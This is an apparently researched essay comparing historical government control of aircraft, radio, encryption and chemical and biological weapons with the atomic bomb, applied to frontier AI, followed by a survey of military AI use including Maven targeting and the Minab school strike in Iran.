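Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Ohio, paid for their own experiments and made the first powered aeroplane flight in December 1903. The War Department had already spent $50,000 on somebody else's powered aeroplane, which failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*. The Army turned the brothers down when they offered it their machine in 1905.

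The Wrights tried to interest other governments, mostly by letter, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. In April 1908 they were still offering aircraft "suitable for military scouting" to the British War Office, in a letter included in the UK National Archives' *Wright Brothers 1908*. The U.S. Army Signal Corps had already signed a contract with them that February, after President Theodore Roosevelt told the Army to investigate their claims, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright Brothers, 1907*.

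The Wrights had already met some of the contract's requirements when an accident ended the 1908 trials. On 17 September, during the last preliminary flight, a propeller cracked at about 125 feet, and the crash killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. He was the Army's first aviation casualty, according to the National Archives' *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (2019). The Army completed the purchase the next year and did not try to take over the invention. It paid $25,000, plus a $5,000 bonus for exceeding the required speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486*.

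By 1917 the United States had fallen far behind Europe in aviation. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch as writing that American airmen fought in aeroplanes designed and almost entirely built in Europe, except for naval crews, who used flying boats made by Glenn Curtiss. The Wrights had sued Curtiss over their patents, and many people blamed such lawsuits for the delay.

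In March 1917 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body, proposed a pool whose members would license their patents to one another at a low fixed rate. The company that held the Wright patents had wanted a royalty of 5 per cent, and the committee offered 1.25 per cent. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee promised more orders to manufacturers who agreed and threatened to take the patents from those who refused. The Wright and Curtiss companies agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. In July the manufacturers set up an association to run the pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

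Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the usual explanation that the government had to end a patent dispute that was holding up production. They argue that officials invented the problem. In an article for Oxford University Press (2014), they point out that the Wright side won its case but never stopped Curtiss from building aircraft. They believe the government abused its position as the main buyer to push the Wright royalty down to about 1 per cent, when Congress considered 5 per cent fair for enemy-owned patents. Crouch also finds little solid evidence that the lawsuits held back American aviation.

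Whichever account is right, the government gained cheap access to the technology without ever owning the manufacturers. The pool lasted until 1975.

### Radio

Radio was also a private invention, but for almost three years the US Navy controlled it nearly as fully as the Army later controlled the bomb. Howeth (1963) writes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that by 1912 the only important radio operating company left in the United States was American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British company founded by the inventor Guglielmo Marconi.

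Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, wanted a permanent government monopoly on radio. He made his case in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter he signed on 30 March 1917 and then marked "Do not send". He argued that radio signals interfere with one another, so "unless somebody controls the means of transmission, nobody can succeed in it". He also feared powerful stations under foreign influence. Congress was already considering a bill that would have let the Navy buy coastal stations and compete for commercial traffic. American Marconi and many radio engineers opposed it, and it was still in committee when the United States entered the war.

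On 6 April 1917, President Wilson ordered the government to take over the radio stations "required for Naval communications", according to CIMSEC, a centre for the study of maritime security. The order gave the Navy control that Congress had not granted by law. The Navy already ran 55 stations and took over 59 commercial ones.

Daniels used the war to make this control harder to reverse. The Navy bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and American Marconi's coastal stations, and by December 1918 it owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald (1918). After the armistice, Daniels again asked Congress for a monopoly. One congressman accused him of buying the stations with public money after the committee had refused to approve the purchase. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. The committee unanimously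 shelved the bill on 16 January 1919, and in July Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

The Navy still wanted to keep British Marconi from dominating radio. Marconi was negotiating for exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful transmitter on which General Electric had spent more than $1 million. In April 1919 two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric's directors to refuse. Bullard told Owen Young, one of the directors, that the president was concerned. The directors agreed, which left General Electric with an expensive machine and no buyer. The officers suggested that the company start an American radio business of its own.

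The naval officers helped draft a charter that promised Navy support for a monopoly, but Daniels would not sign it without consulting Congress and his colleagues. General Electric went ahead anyway. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi and, in October 1919, created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Howeth describes RCA as having a virtual American monopoly of long-distance radio. The company's rules barred foreigners from becoming directors and limited their voting shares to 20 per cent. Bullard could present the government's views at 32 meetings, and he attended 29 of them.

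The government lost its monopoly but achieved one of its main aims, American control of the industry, through a private company. The Navy kept most of the coastal stations, and Congress let it carry private messages where commercial service was inadequate.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Diffie (2007) writes in *Cryptography* that it was largely confined to governments for most of the era of electronic communication. It was too expensive for most businesses, and the work was mostly secret.

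In 1975 and 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford University, worked out how people could communicate securely over an open line without first sharing a secret key. Van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, credits their work with changing how the world protects its communications. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found much the same methods a few years earlier. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997, but that did not stop others from making it independently.

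The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried to slow the spread of this research. One of its employees warned a professional society that presenting the Stanford work at a conference might break export law. The university consulted its lawyers, and the presentation went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). Officials had used such orders to hide the bomb project's inventions, but the NSA was trying to silence people who did not work for the government.

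Export controls lasted longer. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use it freely at home, but firms that wanted to sell one product everywhere often weakened its encryption for all customers. Police and intelligence agencies had a practical reason to resist change. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the agencies had come to rely on electronic eavesdropping and expected commercial encryption to deprive them of it.

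In 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's unique key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to calls. The government wanted companies to adopt the chip voluntarily and bought some telephones containing it. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry objected. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access. Few people bought the telephones, and the government abandoned the plan within about three years.

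On 14 January 2000 the government greatly relaxed its export rules on encryption. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes this as the result of a long struggle with the computer industry, which regarded it as a victory. By then the government had tried secrecy, export licences and an encryption product of its own. It no longer decided who could have the technology, though it remained an important user of encryption and could still spy on people in other ways.

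### Chemical and biological weapons

Private firms and foreign buyers had little say in how governments used poison gas. Germany launched the first large gas attack on 22 April 1915, releasing more than 150 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. The chemist Fritz Haber, who ran a research institute in Berlin, directed the work, and the German chemical industry already made chlorine for other purposes. Britain and France soon used gas too. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war, but it did not win the war for either side.

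In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons. They could still make these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used both gas and biological weapons in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with the same weapons.

Armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although both sides had large stocks. A German chemist looking for insecticides had discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936, and German factories made about 12,000 tons of it. Only Germany had nerve agents, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate with gas against Britain.

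Fear of retaliation was therefore a major reason for restraint. In the German case it was a stronger reason than moral objection, since the same government murdered millions of people in gas chambers. But it does not fully explain why the United States never used gas against Japan, which had little ability to retaliate with gas in 1945. On 29 May, in the same conversation in which he proposed warning Japanese cities before bombing them, Marshall suggested using gas against Japanese troops who held out on the islands. Roosevelt had promised publicly in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and many officers disliked the weapon or doubted that it was worth the trouble. The same government used the atomic bomb ten weeks after Marshall's suggestion, so its restraint with gas was no guide to what it would do with the bomb.

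A state can also give up a weapon it already has. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. But the convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme after signing, hiding much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

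The Soviet government broke the ban on having the weapons and hid its programme from other countries for years, but there is no good evidence that it broke the ban on using them in a war.

### Adoption, control and use

People who predict that a government will "take" a technology may mean that the armed forces will adopt it, that the state will control it, or that someone will use it in war. The table lists these outcomes separately for the four histories and the atomic bomb.

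| Technology | Military adoption | State control | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Complete in the United States, from before the first bomb | Twice, in August 1945 |
| Aircraft | US Army, 1909 | Limited, through orders and the patent pool | Constant from the First World War on |
| Radio | US Navy, from 1899 | Nearly complete in the United States from 1917 to 1920 | Constant from the First World War on |
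| Encryption | Long before computers | Strong until the 1970s, then lost | Constant |
| Poison gas | Germany, 1915 | Strong over the weapons, weaker over the chemicals | Heavy until 1918, rare in Europe afterwards |
| Biological weapons | Several countries by the 1940s | Strong | Japan in China |

Armed forces adopted all six technologies. They made the most use of aircraft, radio and encryption, over which governments had only limited or temporary control. States controlled the other three more tightly but used them much less. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that tight control and heavy use do not have to go together.

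Both datasets record who controlled a technology when it first worked, so the figures of 28 and 59 per cent don't measure the chance that armies will use AI. Military use could be close to certain even if no government ever takes over a frontier developer. The figures also leave out later takeovers, such as when the Navy took over radio two decades after Marconi's first successes, and later losses of control, as with encryption.

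### Starting from the most famous case

Many people start with the Manhattan Project and then look for resemblances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He notes that officials did not take the physicist Leo Szilard seriously until most scientists thought a bomb was possible, and he expects a growing consensus about superintelligence to bring in the government in the same way. He may be right, but his argument would sound less compelling if he had started with the aeroplane. The US Army ignored the Wright brothers until the president intervened, and once convinced, it bought an aeroplane from them instead of taking control of the technology.

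The bomb is famous partly because a government built it in secret and used it to terrible effect. Using it as the model for AI therefore means starting from a case in which government takeover and use are already known to have happened. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that most military technologies are unlike the bomb. If AI becomes an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its own uses secret without controlling the whole AI industry.

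Lists of innovations only partly correct for this, because they leave out government projects that failed, such as the aeroplane on which the War Department spent $50,000. They can therefore show how often the government controlled technologies that worked, but not how often its projects succeed. They can also miss secret work. A historian writing in 1990 would have recorded the new encryption methods as a purely academic invention and would have known little about the Soviet biological programme. Adding secret projects would raise the share under state control, though nobody can say by how much.

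## Why governments centralise some technologies and leave others private

The counts of past innovations show roughly how often the US government took control of a technology, but they don't explain why it owned the atomic bomb and only bought the aeroplane. Four theories offer explanations based on different features of a technology. To show where they differ, this section applies all four to two cases: fissile material in 1942, when the government set out to make it in quantity, and frontier AI in 2026.

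### The two cases feature by feature

| Feature | Fissile material, 1942 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Where the feature pulls AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium, which nobody had yet | Advanced chips, which few factories can make | Towards the bomb |
| Visible facilities | A few enormous plants, which the Army hid behind wartime secrecy | Very large data centres, which companies run openly | Towards the bomb |
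| Ease of copying | Impossible without the material | Easy for anyone who gets the model weights | Both ways |
| Civilian market | None | Large | Away |
| Private capital | None on offer | Pays for most development | Away |
| Expertise | In universities and industrial firms, which worked under government contract | Mostly inside the developers | Away |
| War | A world war, and fear of a German bomb | Rivalry with China, but no war between the two powers | Away |

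The main obstacle in 1942 was the plants, not the ore, as chips are for AI developers. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that uranium ore later proved plentiful and fairly widespread.

AI model weights are easy to copy, which gives a government a reason to guard developers closely but also limits what a takeover can achieve. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), weights can spread around the world within hours, and owning the developer would not let a government recover them.

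The studies that Hatz reviewed mention another difference, the speed of AI progress. Roosevelt formed the first uranium committee nearly three years before the Army joined the bomb project. If a government moved that slowly today, the models it meant to control might already be out of date.

### What firms and armed forces neglect

Ding and Dafoe ask which goods and technologies need attention from the highest levels of government. They call these assets "strategic" and offer a rough formula:

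Strategic level of asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker has little reason to consider, such as the benefit one firm's research brings to other firms. Nationalization, in this formula, means how much the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership, so "rivalry" would be clearer.

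Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset needs all of them to score highly. Machine guns are important, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the externality is close to zero, and so is the overall score. The experimental fusion reactor ITER is important and too expensive for any firm, but 35 nations share the results, so rivalry is close to zero. Aircraft engines score highly on every factor.

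Ding and Dafoe describe three main kinds of externality:

- Barriers that build up over time. Makers of aircraft engines need heavy research spending and long experience, and Chinese firms still lagged behind the leaders despite government support.
- Benefits that spread. Railways made much of the American economy more productive in the nineteenth century, and investors in such a technology can collect only part of the gain.
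- Dependence on a few suppliers. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, so the British blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from an ingredient of explosives.

Fissile material in 1942 scored highly on all three factors. Officials thought it could decide the war, no company would make it on its own, and whichever side had it first would gain at the other's expense. The score fell after the government took over. Ding and Dafoe remark that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take all their effects into account. By 1947 the US government owned the whole programme, so it had no private neglect to correct.

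For AI, Ding and Dafoe think the benefits that spread across the economy matter most, and that investors will probably underfund the work that produces them. That gives a government a reason to fund research and help industries and armed forces adopt AI. This is a weaker reason to own a developer, especially since private investors have spent so heavily since Ding and Dafoe wrote. A country also gains less advantage over its rivals wherever foreign competitors can use published research or copied weights.

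The theory doesn't predict whether a government will own a strategic asset. Oil and computer chips qualify as strategic through all three kinds of externality, yet private companies produce both in the United States. The theory is advice about what officials should do, so it also doesn't reliably predict which assets they will notice. In 1986 US officials negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, although many countries made the simpler types. In 1988 the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for American missiles and rockets surprised the armed forces by announcing that it was closing.

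### Who has the money, the skill and the law

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) models how the state, firms and researchers compete over general-purpose technologies that could bring great wealth and also affect national security. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. These goals stay much the same while bargaining power shifts among the groups.

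| Phase | The state | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and promise | Pays for research that is too risky for investors | Play a small part | Make the discoveries, mostly with public money |
| Commercialisation and proliferation | Comes to depend on commercial products and worries about their spread | Take over most funding and innovation | Turn to industry for money |
| Consolidation and contestation | Uses the law to restrict firms | A few dominate the market and clash with the state | Lose influence |

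The last phase typically begins with a shock, such as a notorious failure or misuse of the technology, which frightens the public and gives the state an opportunity to regulate. In biotechnology, the anthrax attacks of 2001 were a major cause of stricter laws.

Leung rates nuclear technology as low in generality and did not use it as a case, so her model was not meant to explain the bomb. Her list of resources still helps explain why the government took over the bomb's development easily. In 1942 the government had the money and the legal power, while the scientists and industrial firms with the skill had no other customer for a bomb.

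AI developers are in a much stronger position. Leung reports that Amazon spent $16.1 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent company, $13.9 billion on research and development in 2017. The US government's 2019 budget included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the company totals cover all their research, but the government was clearly no longer the main source of money.

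Leung's model therefore predicts that a state will depend more on firms and restrict them more as a technology matures. In 2019 she expected AI companies to face tighter laws, including export controls, and more pressure to serve national defence. She also expected AI researchers to lose political influence, although protests by Google employees had just led the company to give up a Pentagon contract. These predictions point towards soft nationalisation, in which the firms remain privately owned.

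Leung's model predicts conflict better than it predicts who will win. For example, it correctly predicts a fight over encryption exports, but not that the firms would win it. Leung refined the model while studying the three American cases that support it (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography), so they are not a fully independent test. Even these cases only weakly supported her expectation that the public would turn against firms that sold technology to the government.

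Leung found that it matters whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project. The state prioritised security from the start in aerospace and cryptography, but only much later in biotechnology. She classes AI as civilian-first, although the US government paid for much of its early research. A state might be slower to restrict a technology that began as a civilian project, but she considers three cases too few to test this.

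### Cost and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether armed forces adopt a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far they must change to use it. If the innovation is expensive but fits existing forces, only rich states will adopt it. If it is cheap but requires new ways of working, flexible organisations can overtake richer ones that resist change.

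The atomic bomb was extremely expensive, but armed forces needed little reorganisation to use it because existing aircraft could carry it. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that only a few rich or very determined states would build one, which is what happened at first.

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier AI model, but an army can pay for access to a finished one. The harder part is then reorganising to use it. Ding and Dafoe quote Horowitz as calling AI "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon", and they give examples of how badly armed forces can handle such technologies. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants, and the individual services fiercely resisted a common standard. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share its work with the air force.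 German radar detected British bombers attacking two days after Britain declared war, but no fighters took off to intercept them.

State control did not make the German navy and air force cooperate on radar. A government that owned an AI developer would still have to persuade its own departments to use the models well.

Horowitz's theory explains who will use a technology but does little to explain who will own the companies that make it. High cost leads to a government project only when nobody else will pay. In 1942 no investor could expect to earn money from a bomb, whereas AI investors expect to earn a great deal.

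### Which steps have to be secret

The reply to Aschenbrenner that disputes the need for an AI Manhattan Project emphasises secrecy. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the US government mostly buys these things and is often not the largest customer. It can leave them in private hands because military secrets are involved only near the end of production. A rival that knows how to generate electricity still needs particular engineers and blueprints to build a stealth bomber, so taking over the electricity industry would cost a great deal without protecting any secrets.

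On this view, a government needs to control production tightly only from the earliest step it must deny to rivals. For the bomb, that step was making fissile material, which came very early in production and had no large civilian market for a government monopoly to disrupt.

Frontier AI could resemble either electricity or enriched uranium. If an army needs secret data and special software to make any use of a model, the government can buy the model and guard the rest. Aschenbrenner himself supplied some evidence for this in 2024, when he reported that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering test, while a program built around such a model solved 14 to 23 per cent. But this argument weakens as models do more on their own. If the trained model is what rivals cannot reproduce, its weights become the secret, and the government has to worry about security inside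 the company that trained it.

Even then, the government would not have to own the company. Private firms build American bombers and submarines under strict secrecy, and Aschenbrenner used both as examples of how closely the government should guard AI.

Governments sometimes take over a technology to use it rather than to keep it secret. The US Navy took over radio stations in 1917 for this reason, although radio was already a commercial technology. A government at war could likewise take over AI data centres for their computing power, whether or not the models were secret.

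### What pulls AI towards the bomb

All four theories predict that governments will take a strong interest in AI, but none implies that they must own it. All four also imply, for different reasons, that a large civilian market makes ownership less likely. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* similarly concludes that governments end up controlling the strategic uses of a technology without owning the underlying science. Encryption fits this claim poorly, because the US government kept control of its own uses but lost control of almost everyone else's.

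The theories differ most on copying. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, an advance that quickly leaks to rivals is less strategic because no nation keeps the benefit, whereas in Leung's model a state restricts firms because it fears such leaks. Both can be right at different times, since a government has most reason to step in before an AI model's weights leak and much less afterwards.

Three features of AI make it more like the bomb. The strongest is severe cyber capability. Frontier models can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, so a trained model is already close to being a cyber weapon. This undermines the comparison with electricity, at least for models without effective safeguards. But companies can use the same capability to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so it also has a civilian market.

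Because chip production is concentrated, a government can also exert control over AI without owning any developer, by deciding who may buy chips or the machines that make them. However, no single country controls the whole supply. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote, and the two warned that restricting sales to China could hand business to European and Japanese competitors.

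The small number of AI developers makes control easier because officials have only a few firms to watch, but this advantage is less stable than the scarcity of fissile material. In 2019, Leung listed seven companies whose AI capabilities far exceeded everyone else's: Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Baidu. A government that had taken over all seven would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's leading developers.

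These features make close supervision of AI developers likely, but they don't outweigh the differences in ownership and markets. Peace is the difference that could disappear fastest. In 1942 the war gave the government money, secrecy and contractors who felt a patriotic duty to help. A war between the United States and China would probably bring back all three, and private investors would have much less power to resist government control.

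### Leaders who want control for themselves

None of the four theories includes a leader's personal wish for power. Leung assumes that the state pursues growth, security and military strength, and Ding and Dafoe advise a strategist who cares about the national interest. This omission matters little in the case of the bomb, because Roosevelt showed no great desire to control atomic energy in 1939 and Alexander Sachs had to talk him into acting.

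The case of Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary who wanted a permanent monopoly on radio, is a better test of how much personal ambition matters. His ambition affected how far the Navy went in taking control of radio while it had the chance, but it could not make up for the end of the war or a lack of support in Congress. Leslie Groves likewise failed to get the strong military role he wanted in atomic energy, although the government kept its monopoly. In both cases, personal ambition affected the form of government control more than whether it lasted.

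Personal ambition could matter more with AI than with the atomic bomb. A bomb is of little use to a president against his domestic opponents, but AI could help a leader watch them or do work that human officials might refuse to do. A leader could therefore want control of AI even in peacetime and without a foreign rival, and this would be most dangerous where courts and legislatures are weak. The motive is also hard to detect, because the leader would probably cite national security. The best evidence of it would be a government that demanded control over surveillance and policing uses but showed little interest in protecting the model weights from foreign spies.

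## How armed forces already use AI

Governments can use an AI developer's models in war without owning the developer. The US armed forces already use commercial AI for paperwork, planning and choosing targets, and other countries' forces use it for at least some of these tasks. Officials have confirmed part of this, but much of the rest comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists.

### Contracts and office work

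In November 2024 the American data company Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classified government networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon then signed contracts directly with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $800 million in total, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

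On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put advanced AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the partners as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. By then the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over the limits the company set on Claude's use.

Most US military users work with AI through GenAI.mil, a secure platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. By then, more than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). The Navy had told its commands to move to the platform by 30 April.

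GenAI.mil is used for unclassified work, mostly on documents. The department told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used it to produce an operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the department's own account of one exercise, and some service members doubt that the platform does much beyond memos and slides. Officials told reporters that they do not intend to use the platform's models for combat and are developing other AI for that.

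### Use in military operations

The table sorts the main reported uses by the quality of the evidence.

| Use | Evidence |
|---|---|
| US: GenAI.mil for unclassified work | Confirmed |
| US: Maven software for choosing targets and weapons in Iran | Confirmed in outline by senior officials |
| US: Claude in the strikes on Iran | Reported from unnamed sources |
| US: Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president | Reported from unnamed sources |
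| US: AI that selects and strikes targets on its own | Denied by the Pentagon |
| Israel: AI that marks people in Gaza as militants | Reported from unnamed sources; denied by the Israeli military |
| Ukraine: drones that partly steer themselves to a target | Confirmed by a manufacturer |
| China: AI in targeting and command | Asserted by outside analysts, with few details |

The Maven Smart System is targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and Google left after its employees protested. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Senior US officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US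 Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process large amounts of data. He said humans still made the final decisions on what to attack and when (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

Claude's part in the war is less certain. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarises the account of the Washington Post's sources, who said that the platform containing Claude ranked targets in real time and that US forces had also used it in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that a week into the war the Pentagon had still not explained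 how it was using Claude.

In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists anonymously that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

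In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target on their own once an operator has picked it. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Manufacturers rarely understate what their products can do, so this is good evidence of the limits of automatic targeting.

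Little is publicly known about particular Chinese systems. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI into both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China among the countries where AI has become part of targeting. In 2024 researchers at Chinese army institutes described a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built from Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released to the public. Their paper does not prove that any Chinese unit uses such a chatbot.

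### From data to missile

CSIS describes how Maven's users get from raw data to a strike:

1. Data in. The software collects satellite images, drone video, radar readings, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Model output. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. A language model such as Claude can look for patterns across thousands of these detections and answer questions in plain English.
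3. Human review. Analysts check the labels. In a planned campaign, lawyers and commanders also examine the target.
4. Strike. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft or missiles by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one and orders the attack.
5. Later assessment. Drones and satellites show what the weapon did.

Maven saves a lot of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

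Errors can enter at every step. Maven's image models identify objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. But the best-documented failure began with an old record that people had not corrected.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials involved in it described its findings anonymously to Bloomberg, whose article also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

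| Step | What went wrong, according to the officials |
|---|---|
| Data in | The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although it had been openly a school for years |
| Model output | Maven's users got the site back as a recommended target for the first day |
| Human review | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence; no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site |
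| Strike | Nothing is known to have failed; the missiles hit the site on the list |
| Later assessment | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but it has not publicly said so |

An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the targeting database. Other people reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

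They are right about where the error came from, but the way Central Command used the software probably made the error harder to catch. Staff once took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but for this war they did much of that work in minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time for checks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. That may be true of the software, but in the Minab case officials reduced the checking while speeding up the work.

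Nobody knows whether a slower process would have spared the school. The investigators were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about it, and American forces made such mistakes before Maven became central to their operations. In August 2021, for example, they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said the checks had already caught some anomalies. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. President Trump said in July that people might never be able to establish what happened.

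### The rules on human judgement

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. American policy allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. However, their designers must allow commanders and operators an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

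Pentagon officials are preparing to relax current practice. In April 2026 they approved a new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output that no human has checked, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary.

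In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine version of the same report. The deadline fell in September, so the 2023 rules may soon change. People also disagree about what the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

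The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, which officials could change without breaking the directive. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike destroyed a school despite human approval because the person who approved the target had the same wrong information as the software.

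### Whether a president could stop it

In 1945 the United States had so few atomic bombs and targets for them that Stimson could remove Kyoto from the list by name. In Iran, there were more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners did not choose targets at that pace, because they had prepared many of them beforehand, but no defence secretary could have studied each one as Stimson studied Kyoto.

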